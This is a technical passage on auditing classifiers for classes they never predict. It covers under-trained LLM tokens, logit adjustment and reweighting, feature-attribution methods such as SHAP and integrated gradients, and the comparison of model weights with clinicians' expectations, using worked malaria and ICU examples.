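Land and Bartolo tested about 2% of each model's tokens regardless of how many were under-trained, so a low share of under-trained tokens among those tested does not mean that the indicator failed. GPT-NeoX probably has few under-trained tokens because its developers built its vocabulary from the same text they trained it on. A very high share, as in Qwen1.5, suggests that more under-trained tokens lie beyond the 2% cutoff.

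To find out how many tokens the screening missed, Land and Bartolo prompted one model, OLMo v1.7, with all 49,575 testable tokens. They confirmed that 191 were faulty, of which 175 (92%) were among the 993 most suspicious tokens (2% of those tested). The indicators also correlated with how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data, which is public.

Under-trained tokens are a different problem from unreachable classes. Grivas and colleagues found no unreachable classes in GPT-2, but Land and Bartolo confirmed dozens of under-trained tokens in two versions of it.

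A token's weights sometimes did not match the model's behaviour. In Jamba, the marker that opens a text has weights typical of a well-trained token, but the model gives it a probability of at most about one in a hundred million, because the marker appears only as input and is never a prediction target. Other tokens fail the prompting test because the model tends to use one language and translates them. Some tokens pass the test but still cause errors in ordinary use.

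The indicators also depend on how developers apply weight decay. An earlier version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on its input vectors, so Land and Bartolo could not identify unused tokens from the norms of those vectors and had to rely on the output weights.

Later work has refined both steps. *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, which gave a reliable reference direction. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchMiner, a detector that looks for tokens that make the model very uncertain about its next prediction, instead of relying on known patterns in the weights.

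*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) skipped the screening and tested whole vocabularies by asking models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of tokens failed at least one task, far more than the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. But a model can miscount a token's letters and still predict the token correctly, so the 17% does not estimate how many tokens the model fails to predict.

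Tang and colleagues also tried to repair the faulty tokens. Deleting the rules that form these tokens in Llama fixed 37% of them but broke 10% of the normal ones, so the overall failure rate rose. Replacing each faulty token with a separately tested sequence of other tokens fixed 85% on average across ten models, without breaking normal tokens.

### Shifting the scores

The simplest repair for a rare class leaves the feature weights alone. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, shift the scores according to class frequency. In the version applied after training, the model predicts the class with the highest value of

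logit_k − τ·ln π_k,

where π_k is the class's share of the training data and τ sets the strength of the shift. The reasoning is that a class's probability is proportional to its share multiplied by how typical the input is of that class. With τ = 1, subtracting the logarithm removes the share, as if all classes were equally common.

The shift also causes more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and after the shift the model correctly labels 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. It finds 8 sick patients but also flags 198 healthy ones, so only 4% of the patients it flags are sick. A smaller τ causes fewer false alarms. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023), which applied the adjustment during training, found that a stronger adjustment helped rare classes and hurt the others, and settled on τ = 1/4.

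The shift works as intended only if the model's probabilities are accurate for the training data, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out. It also assumes that each class looks the same in use as in training, which *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions for rare classes. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the training shares with the shares implied by the model's predictions. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in models that already had other repairs.

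Because the shift is the same for every input, it is equivalent to changing the bias terms. It cannot correct a wrong feature weight, as the malaria example showed, or separate classes that have collapsed onto one vector. If those classes have equal shares, the shift raises their scores by the same amount.

Kang and colleagues instead divide each weight vector by its norm raised to a power between 0 and 1. This partly evens out the lengths without retraining, but it leaves the directions unchanged, so it cannot undo a collapse either.

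### Reweighting and retraining

Developers can also make errors on rare classes count more during training. For two classes, Li and colleagues showed that weighting each class by the inverse of its size makes the average probability the classifier assigns to the correct label equal for both. If the common class averages above 0.5, so does the rare one. With three or more classes, their equations have too few constraints to guarantee equal averages.

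Repeating the rare examples has a similar effect. Fang and colleagues found that, at R = 1,000 on FashionMNIST, it raised rare-class accuracy from 20% to 57% in the best case, but only from 5.5% to 8.1% in the worst. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they picked the best of four repetition rates by test accuracy. Repeating each rare example 1,000 times, which would have balanced the classes, was never the best choice.

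Reweighting has little effect on a large network that can fit all its training examples perfectly. Retraining only the last layer avoids this if there are enough examples relative to the number of features. Kang and colleagues froze the earlier layers, reset the last one and trained it for ten more rounds, sampling each class equally often. They found that ordinary training on unequal classes had produced good features, which meant that much of the difficulty with rare classes lay in the last layer.

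Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated how much extra weight the rare class should get during this retraining. The usual choice is the ratio of the class sizes. For two classes and squared-error loss, their formula for equal error rates simplifies to

(n_common − d/2) / (n_rare − d/2),

where d is the number of features and each n is the number of retraining examples in that class. With 200 features, 800 common and 200 rare examples, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. If the rare class has no more than d/2 examples, no weight can make the error rates equal, and the rare class always does worse.

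The derivation assumes that each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud in feature space. Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs, counting only the two or three dimensions that captured 99% of the variation in the features. With 20 retraining examples, the formula gave a clearly lower error for the worse-off class than the usual ratio did. On one dataset, the usual ratio was still not the best choice with 1,000 examples, even though the two weights are nearly equal at that size. The improvement comes from a larger weight on the rare class, which generally raises the common class's error.

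### What an auditor can conclude

A low bias term or a short vector is a reason to test a class sooner, especially when the value stands out from those of classes with similar numbers of training examples. Neither shows that the model misses patients, because a low bias term may be correct for a rare disease, and a short vector may result from the training method or the choice of weight table.

Two nearly identical weight vectors are stronger evidence, because the difference between them is the same whichever version of the weight table the software stores. They also conflict with any expert expectation about which features separate the two classes. If a doctor expects a rash to favour one rare disease over another, but the rash weights for the two diseases are almost equal, the model has not learned to use the rash to tell them apart.

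The difference between two classes' weight vectors can sometimes prove that the classifier never predicts one of them. Features can change the margin between classes k and j by at most the length of w_k − w_j times the length of the feature vector. Suppose the first length is 0.01 and no feature vector is longer than 50. The features can then contribute at most 0.5, so if class k's bias term is 0.8 lower than class j's, class k can never be predicted. The proof requires a guaranteed limit on the length of the feature vector, and the largest length in a sample of inputs is not enough because other inputs could exceed it.

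Without such a limit, the auditor has to test the suspicious classes on real or constructed cases, as Land and Bartolo did with prompts. Also testing a random selection of the remaining classes would show how many faults the weights did not reveal.

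## What feature attributions reveal about a class that was not predicted

A deep network has no single weight for a symptom or a pixel, so an auditor has to compare a doctor's expectations with feature attributions instead. Most tools explain only the class the model predicted. An auditor looking for a missing class has to change that setting, and even then the attributions leave out part of why the model didn't predict that class.

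### Four ways to compute an attribution

The gradient of a score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes slightly. In a linear classifier it equals the feature weight, so it is an obvious substitute for the weight in other classifiers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a one-feature network that shows the gradient's weakness. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature caused the whole rise.

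Their own method, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. For a score F, the attribution of feature i is

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the one-feature network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average of 0.5, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives the feature the full credit of 1.

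Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned them into a general attribution method called SHAP. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in the set S keep the patient's values and the others take values from reference inputs. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

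φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In words, the features join one at a time, and φ_i is the average change in the score when feature i joins, over all possible orders. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on them. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and the linear model's coefficients are the attributions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that LIME originally fits the probability of the class, but one could fit its logit instead.

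These methods can disagree even when each works as designed. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two features, and the features go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values give each feature half. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about LIME and SHAP, which rest on different assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A mismatch with a doctor's expectations may therefore come from the method, so an auditor should choose the method before seeing any results.

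### Explaining the class that lost

Sundararajan and colleagues followed the usual practice of computing image attributions for the highest-scoring class. The malaria classifier shows what an auditor misses by explaining only that class. For a linear score with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Suppose half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough and a tenth have travelled recently. The table gives the Shapley values for three scores for the same patient, who has a fever and has travelled recently but has no cough.

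| Score explained | Base value | Fever | No cough | Travel | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu's logit | 2.75 | +1.00 | −0.75 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Malaria's logit | −1.30 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +1.80 | 1.5 |
| Malaria's margin over flu | −4.05 | −0.25 | +1.00 | +1.80 | −1.5 |

The model predicts flu, so a standard tool would show the first row. Travel has an attribution of zero there, so a doctor might conclude that the model ignores it. In the second row, all three attributions favour malaria, which looks right, just as malaria's weights did. Only the third row shows that fever counts against malaria when malaria is compared with flu. Travel favours malaria in that row, as the doctor expects, but the model still predicts flu.

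The third row is the second minus the first. This subtraction works with integrated gradients and Shapley values for any model, including a deep network, as long as both explanations use the same baseline or reference inputs.

In a deep network, explaining only the logit of the class that was not predicted can fail to isolate the evidence for that class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* describes a 2018 experiment with a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network layer by layer, highlighted both animals whichever of the two classes it was explaining. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra when explaining "zebra". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) likewise proposes asking "Why P, rather than Q?" instead of "Why P?".

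Explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit also brings in the rivals. If z_k is the logit of class k and p_k its probability, the gradient of p_k is

p_k · Σ_j p_j · ∂(z_k − z_j)/∂x_i,

which averages the margins over all rivals, weighted by their probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) considers this contrast the main value of the method it examined. For a missing class, however, the factor p_k can make every attribution tiny. Explaining the logarithm of the probability removes that factor. The margin over the winner is still easier to compare with a doctor's statement about two diseases, because it does not mix in the others.

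### The base value

The attributions in each row of the table add up to the final score minus the base value. For malaria's margin, they add up to 2.55 and raise the margin from −4.05 to −1.5. Integrated gradients attributions add up this way for every differentiable model, and so do exact Shapley values. The bias terms are the same at the baseline and at the input, so they cancel out of the attributions and affect only the base value.

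The attributions therefore don't show an omission caused by a low bias term. Raising malaria's bias term by 2, as in the earlier repair, lifts the base margin to −2.05 and the final margin to +0.5 but leaves the three attributions unchanged. An auditor who saw only the attributions could not tell the repaired model from the one that misses every malaria patient.

Reporting the base value solves part of this problem, but only if the auditor calculates it correctly. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives the base value as the bias term alone. The base value and the attributions sum to the model's output only if the base value also includes each weight multiplied by its feature's average. Using −3.0 instead of −4.05 here would give a final margin of −0.45, which would make the malaria patient appear much closer to the decision boundary.

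For a linear model with known feature ranges, adding each feature's largest possible attribution to the base value gives the highest margin any patient can reach. For malaria over flu, these attributions total 3.05 and the highest margin is −1.0, which matches the table of all eight patients. This calculation does not work for deep networks, where a feature's attribution depends on the values of the other features.

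A better baseline may not help explain a missing class. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. This is sensible for the predicted class, but a missing class may also have a probability near zero at the input, which leaves almost nothing to attribute. If the auditor explains the margin between malaria and flu instead, a score near zero requires a baseline on the border between the two classes, and the closest real patient in the example has a margin of −1.0.

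Other baselines can hide the wrong fever weight. With a flu patient who has a fever and a cough, a seemingly natural comparison for the missed malaria patient, fever's attribution is zero because both patients have a fever. Absence of cough and travel get +2.0 each, so nothing in the explanation looks wrong.

Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that the attributions then add up to the score minus the average baseline score. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another path, which changes each feature's share but not the total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, after other researchers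 found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. One of those sets requires attributions to add up to the difference from the baseline score, so the blind spot follows from it. These improvements may divide the difference more sensibly, but the auditor still has to examine the baseline score separately.

### When Shapley values misrank features

Shapley values can give zero to the only feature that matters for a prediction. Suppose a program numbers its diagnoses 0, 1 and 4. It gives diagnosis 1 to everyone with a rash. Patients without a rash get 0 if they cough and 4 if they do not. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and a tool computes Shapley values for the diagnosis number of a patient with both symptoms, the rash gets a value of zero.

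The average number is 1.5. If rash is added first, the average falls to 1, a change of −0.5. If cough is added first, the average falls to 0.5, and adding rash then raises it to 1, a change of +0.5. The two changes cancel, so rash has a Shapley value of zero, even though rash alone determines whether this patient gets diagnosis 1. Cough has a Shapley value of −0.5.

An attribution tool can give zero to a feature that decides the class, partly because it treats class labels as quantities. If the tool instead explains the margin between two classes' scores, a yes/no feature that alone decides which class scores higher can't get an attribution of zero, provided both of its values occur in the reference inputs and the tool fills in missing features independently. Switching such a feature on always moves the margin in the same direction, so its contributions can't cancel out.

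The ranking can still mislead. Suppose a class's margin over its rival is +1 for all patients with a rash. For patients without a rash, it is −1 if they do not cough and −9 if they do. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, a patient with neither symptom has Shapley values of −2 for the missing rash and +3 for the missing cough. Cough ranks first, although it never changes which of the two classes scores higher. An auditor should therefore read a Shapley ranking as ordering features by their effect on the score, and change a feature directly to find out whether it affects the prediction.

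When features are correlated, the scores also depend on how the missing features are filled in. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two methods. The first draws the missing features from the reference inputs regardless of the features already known, as in the calculations above. The second draws only values that are typical given the known features. If travellers have fevers more often than other patients, the second method gives travel a share of flu's score, even though flu's travel weight is zero. An auditor could then conclude that the model uses a feature it ignores, so the first method is safer for this purpose. But the first method can produce unrealistic inputs, which cause other problems.

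### Masking can favour one class

LIME and SHAP rely on estimates of what the model would predict without certain features. For images, programs commonly remove features by painting over parts of the picture, often in black. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) masked irrelevant regions of a brain scan, and a tumour-detection network's prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking systematically shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided the central regions where tumours are most likely.

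Such a shift, known as missingness bias, distorts the explanation of a missed tumour. If the classifier treats black patches as evidence of health, uncovering any region raises the tumour score, whatever it shows. The explanation can then attribute the tumour score to irrelevant regions.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and replaces its logits z with Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the prediction on a masked input matches the network's prediction on the complete one. With this correction, the brain-scan regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest better preserved the model's original confidence. MCal also reduced the shift in predictions on datasets of text and patient measurements. On the brain scans, however, retraining the network on masked scans reduced the shift more than MCal did. For one type of decision-tree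 model, the built-in handling of missing values made the shift worse on two datasets.

The correction suits the tumour example, because the network recognises tumours in complete scans, but it works poorly for a class that the model never predicts. MCal is fitted to the model's own predictions, so such a class is never one of its targets, and lowering that class's score can always improve the fit. The measure of missingness bias compares only how often the model predicts each class before and after masking, so it shows no change for a class with a count of zero both times. An auditor would do better to mask with realistic values or to check the finding on complete inputs.

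### Evidence that is not in the picture

A class can also lose because the input contains something that counts against it. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. They trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to red and blue pixels and a negative one to green. On images without a green pixel, the attributions for that output highlighted red and blue pixels. They could not highlight green because those images contained none.

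Their remedy is to explain a class on images from other classes. For example, explaining the class "no green pixel" on an image that has a green pixel gives that pixel a negative attribution. This problem does not arise in the malaria table, because the absence of a cough has its own column there, while an image has no separate feature for each thing it lacks.

Hesse and colleagues also looked for such neurons in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each neuron in the last layer before the output, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch chosen because it activated the neuron least lowered it to 0.94. In a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, the chosen patch lowered the average only from −0.14 to −0.24, and random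 patches accounted for part of that drop.

Their experiment with skin lesions shows how a feature's absence from a class's training examples can cause a network to miss that class. In the training data, every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it and no malignant lesion did. They trained one network normally. During training, they discouraged a second network from using the patch as evidence for "benign", and a third from using it either as evidence for "benign" or as evidence against "malignant". The table gives the share of lesions each network labelled correctly, averaged over five runs.

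| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Benign, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 0% | 4% |
| Patch discouraged for "benign" | 88% | 17% | 66% |
| Patch discouraged for both classes | 88% | 43% | 74% |

The normal network detected almost every malignant lesion in images without a patch, but none in images with one. Explanations of malignant training images could not have revealed this failure, because none of those images contained a patch. The third network still missed 57% of malignant lesions when a patch was present. Hesse and colleagues concluded that it was largely free of the bias because it matched the 81% average accuracy of a network trained without patches, but that comparison used images without patches.

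An auditor should therefore compute attributions for the suspected class on many inputs where the classifier did not predict it, including inputs that truly belong to other classes. In the lesion experiment, this roughly doubled the computation needed for training. Hesse and colleagues also warn that attributions can be noisy, so a negative value does not by itself prove that the concept suppresses the class. Adding or removing the concept and rerunning the model is a more direct test.

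### Counterfactuals and anchors

Some explanations describe where the prediction changes instead of dividing a score among the features. A counterfactual explanation, for example, shows the closest input that gets a different label. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked in *XAudit* how much such explanations help an auditor who cannot see the model. The auditor submits inputs to find out whether changing a particular feature can ever change the prediction, and the model's owner returns a label and an explanation for each input.

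For a linear classifier with two labels, one counterfactual is enough to find the relative weights of the features. The shortest path to the other label is perpendicular to the boundary, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. A feature that does not change has a weight of zero.

The method also works well on the malaria example if the auditor asks specifically for the closest input labelled malaria. For the patient with a fever and a recent journey, that input lies just past a fever value of 0.91, a cough value of −0.36 and a travel value of 1.36. The changes from the patient's values are in the proportions −0.5, −2.0 and 2.0, which are the weight differences between malaria and flu. A doctor would see at once that less fever makes malaria more likely in this classifier. Because the margin is zero at the boundary, the counterfactual also reveals the bias difference on the same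 scale, which attributions do not.

No patient has a cough value of −0.36. If the auditor allows only values of 0 and 1, the search finds no input labelled malaria, which shows that the classifier misses that class. Counterfactuals are harder to interpret in deep networks because the closest input with another label may differ from the original by a tiny, meaningless change to many pixels. Yadav and colleagues also note that it can be computationally hard to verify that an input is the closest.

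An anchor explanation gives a region around the input where the model always, or almost always, assigns the same label. Yadav and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the model's owner can truthfully return anchors that give no information beyond the label. But on a dataset about incomes, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear classifier to a given accuracy.

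For decision trees, the explanation was the path of yes/no tests that led to the prediction. On a tree with 188 nodes trained on the same income data, the auditor needed 11 queries on average to find out that the tree used a person's sex, compared with 248 for random testing. These results assume that the owner answers truthfully. They are also about detecting a feature's influence, so they don't guarantee that an auditor would find a missing class.

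Anchors can still prove that a class is missing if they hold without exception and together cover every possible input. In the malaria example, two anchors are enough because the classifier predicts flu for every patient with a fever and a cold for every patient without one. Travel has an attribution of +1.80 in malaria's margin, but it never changes the prediction. A doctor who expected travel to change at least some diagnoses could have found this by testing four pairs of patients who differed only in whether they had travelled.

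## Collecting expert expectations and comparing them with the model

Weights and attributions show which features a classifier counts for and against a class. To judge whether any are counted wrongly, an auditor also needs to know which features should count, in a form that can be compared with a list of numbers.

### The procedure

The steps below combine methods from several studies, none of which used all of them.

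1. Choose the classes. A class that the field uses but the model's output list lacks is already a finding. From the rest, the auditor picks classes with few predictions for their number of cases, unusually low bias terms or nearly identical weight vectors, and adds a few at random. For each class, the auditor notes the rivals it is likely to lose to.
2. Ask several experts, separately and before they see the model. For each class and rival, they state which features should count for or against the class (the sign), which should matter most (the rank), and which must be present for the class to be a sensible answer (the necessity). They also describe a few typical cases that should get the label.
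3. Put the features on one scale. A weight per degree of temperature and a weight per year of age are not comparable, so the auditor multiplies each weight by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies between patients.
4. Compute the differences between the class's weights and the rival's. For a deep network, compute attributions for the margin on many inputs.
5. Compare signs, ranks and top features with the experts' statements, and run the typical cases through the model.
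6. Send the disagreements to case review, where experts look at real cases and decide whether the model, the data or the expectation is wrong.

### What the agreement measures ignore

The usual measures for step 5 come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They asked 25 data scientists when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Most said explanations disagree when they have different top features, a different order or opposite signs. Almost none compared the sizes of the numbers, because 24 of the 25 thought sizes from different methods were not comparable. A doctor's "strongly" is also hard to compare with a weight of 2.0, so the same measures suit an audit, although Krishna and colleagues did not design them for that.

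Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. Sign agreement counts only those shared features that also have the same sign. Rank correlation compares the order of all the features of interest:

1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

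Suppose a doctor expects travel to be the strongest evidence for malaria over flu, fever to be evidence for malaria too, and cough to be weak evidence against it. With the same mix of patients as in the attribution example, the original model's scaled differences are −0.25 for fever, −1.0 for cough and +0.6 for travel. The table compares the doctor's expectations with that model and the two repairs tried earlier.

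| Model | Patients labelled malaria | Signs that agree | Top-two agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | −0.5 |
| Bias term raised to 0 | travellers without a cough, feverish or not | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | −0.5 |
| Fever weight raised to 3.5 | feverish travellers without a cough | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | −1.0 |

The best of the three models has the worst possible rank correlation. Raising the fever weight corrected its sign but also moved fever ahead of travel, which the doctor had ranked first. Rank correlation compares the order of features by size and ignores their signs, so correcting the sign did not improve it. Sign agreement improved, but it would have improved just as much with a fever difference of +0.01, which would have left the model unable to predict malaria. Top-two agreement stayed at one half throughout, though the shared feature changed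 from travel to fever.

None of the measures distinguishes the first two models, because none includes the bias term, but the doctor's other statements do distinguish them. The original model fails the typical case of a feverish traveller without a cough, and the second model fails if the doctor also wrote that nobody without a fever should get the label malaria. These two kinds of statement are more useful than a ranking for finding a missing class.

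The scaling in step 3 makes the difference for travel small because few patients travel and the feature therefore varies little, even though almost every malaria patient may have travelled. Without scaling, travel and cough would tie for first place, and the rank correlation would be 0 for all three models. When the records contain enough true cases, the auditor can measure how much each feature helps to separate malaria patients from flu patients by multiplying its weight difference by the gap between its averages in the two groups.

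*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) used rank correlation over all features instead of counting the features ranked in the same position. It compared signs only patient by patient. In a nonlinear model, a feature can favour a diagnosis in one patient and count against it in another, and averaging over patients would hide this.

### Disagreement that arises by chance

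Top-k lists overlap much more by chance when there are few features. With seven features, two random lists of five share 71% of their entries on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 is no better than chance. An auditor should calculate this baseline before interpreting a score.

Retraining can change a ranking too. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of retrained models. It measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either list. The average overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree ensemble but only 0.38 for a simple neural network. An expert's list that matched one copy of the network perfectly would therefore share only two or three of its five features, on average, with another copy's list. Between different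 types of model, the average overlap was 0.44.

Correlated features cause the most trouble. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset often disagreed about which of two similar measurements mattered more. For the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, the order flipped in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. The order of other pairs flipped in 28% to 42% of comparisons. It makes more sense to ask an expert about "size" as a whole and compare the answer with the combined contributions of the size measurements.

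The disagreement between attribution methods described earlier adds more noise. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. On a text classifier, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well on image regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

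An auditor who can retrain the model can check whether a mismatch persists. If it disappears, it came from chance in training, not from the data. The auditor still has to test the copy in use, because that copy has the mismatch and patients get its predictions.

### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed study of collecting expectations from experts. It used the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-II, an earlier release of the hospital database mentioned above, to predict from 17 features which patients would die in hospital.

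The researchers asked clinicians about rules because asking about thousands of patients would have taken too long. A program called RuleFit built many small decision trees and turned their branches into rules, which are yes/no conditions such as age over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score. It then fitted a logistic regression that gave most rules a weight of zero, leaving 126 rules.

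Fifteen hospital and intensive-care clinicians read a description of the group of patients covered by each rule, next to the averages for all patients. They rated each group's risk of death on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase", without seeing how many of the group had died. This took them 41 minutes on average.

Gennatas and colleagues ranked the 126 rules twice, by clinicians' average risk rating and by death rate, and subtracted the first rank from the second. Overall, patients died more often in the groups that clinicians considered riskier. The researchers investigated the rules with the largest gaps, including one that ranked 49 places higher in risk by clinicians' ratings than by death rate.

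Some gaps came from errors in the data. Clinicians expected patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures responsiveness, to die more often than they did. But the database gave the lowest score to intubated patients, whose responsiveness staff could not assess. Of the 6,493 intubated patients, 19% died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 non-intubated patients who scored below 8.

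Another gap concerned the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air. Clinicians rated a high ratio as a good sign, which it is, but the death rate was higher than they expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of whom were not intubated, and the researchers had filled in the average of 332.6. This put those patients just below the rules' cut-offs of about 337 and 342, so most patients above the cut-offs were intubated. Above 337, 13% of intubated patients died, compared with 4.6% of the others, which fits what the clinicians had said. Intubation was not among the 17 features, but the model could infer it from this pattern.

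This case also shows how agreement can hide a fault. The oxygen ratio was the most important feature for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings, so the top features would have matched in a comparison. But the clinicians were thinking of lung function, while the model used the ratio as a sign of intubation.

In other cases the clinicians were wrong. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise stable, and underestimated the risk from high levels of urea and bilirubin in the blood.

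The researchers then removed the most disputed rules and tested the remaining model. It did worse than the model with all the rules on other patients from MIMIC-II, but better on the same patients after the database team had recoded their records, and on new patients from the following four years. It also needed only about 400 training patients to reach its best performance, compared with 800 for the model with all the rules. But performance fell when the researchers kept only the 53 rules for which clinicians' assessments matched the data most closely.

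The study has two limits as a way to find missing predictions. It compared the clinicians' ratings with death rates, not with the model's weights, and a group's death rate reflects everything its patients have in common. The clinicians also rated only rules that the program had selected from about 2,000, so they could object to something the model had learned but could not mention something it had failed to learn. Gennatas and colleagues suggest that rating all 2,000 rules might give better results, though it would take much more of the clinicians' time.

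### Asking what an image classifier should know

In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) asked people directly for what a model lacked. Their system, Scalpel-HS, looks for images that a classifier mislabels with high confidence and describes the reason in words.

The method gives two groups of people different tasks. The first group sees an image, of a kitchen for example, with a list of objects and relations that a program has detected. They correct the list, rate how relevant each item is for recognising a kitchen, add missing items and mark the smallest set that would be enough. This describes what the model should use. The second group sees the same image with highlights on the pixels that most influenced the prediction. They name the highlighted objects, which describes what the model actually uses.

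The comparison produces statements such as "kitchen, missing oven, predicted as conference room". Because annotating every image would be too expensive, the system groups similar images and shows people one image from each group. It then flags other images in the group if the classifier is confident about them.

To know which faults the networks had, the researchers planted nine in the training data, which consisted of 60,000 photographs of nine types of room, and trained two kinds of network on it. For six of the faults, they removed an object from the images of one class only, such as ovens from kitchens or sofas from living rooms, so that the network would miss that class when the object was present. The other three faults led the network to rely too much on an object. The researchers tested the networks on 1,000 images from the same collection, Places, and 3,224 from another, MIT67. Crowd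 workers annotated 300 images from each collection.

The table compares the results for missed classes with those of UUB, the search method by Lakkaraju and colleagues described earlier. Recall here is the share of the confident errors that a method found.

| Network and test images | Scalpel-HS precision | Scalpel-HS recall | UUB precision | UUB recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Places | 71% | 53% | 55% | 63% |
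| ResNet, MIT67 | 65% | 44% | 48% | 38% |
| DenseNet, Places | 58% | 68% | 55% | 65% |
| DenseNet, MIT67 | 70% | 36% | 46% | 27% |

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report that Scalpel-HS was best on every measure, but in the first row, UUB found more of the errors. They also report that Scalpel-HS's F1 score was 31% higher than UUB's, which matches the average over all eight comparisons, including those for objects the network relied on too much. For missed classes on Places, the gains were only 3% and 5%.

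Results varied widely between faults. On Places, the system found all 98 errors on living rooms with a sofa, with no false alarms. For conference rooms with a woman at a table, it found 4 of 16 errors, and over 90% of the images it flagged were false alarms.

Asking annotators what the model should have learned added 5% to both precision and recall, compared with only describing what it had learned. This is a modest gain for a second round of annotation, though it helped precision more when few images were annotated. The annotators were not experts and did not need to be, because most people know what belongs in a kitchen. For rare diseases, the gap between what crowd workers and specialists can supply would be much larger.

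Of these studies, Scalpel-HS comes closest to testing the audit, but it removed objects from a class rather than removing the whole class. A brief literature search found no study that tested whether comparing expert expectations with weights or attributions reveals a class that a model never predicts, so it is unknown how often the audit would find one.

### Comparing with a model trained on real outcomes

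Recorded outcomes can replace some of the experts' work. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) audited risk scores with secret formulas by training two models on the same people and features. The mimic model learns to reproduce the score, and the outcome model learns to predict the real outcome. If the two models treat a feature differently, this suggests that the score uses that feature in a way the outcomes don't justify.

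Both models have the form

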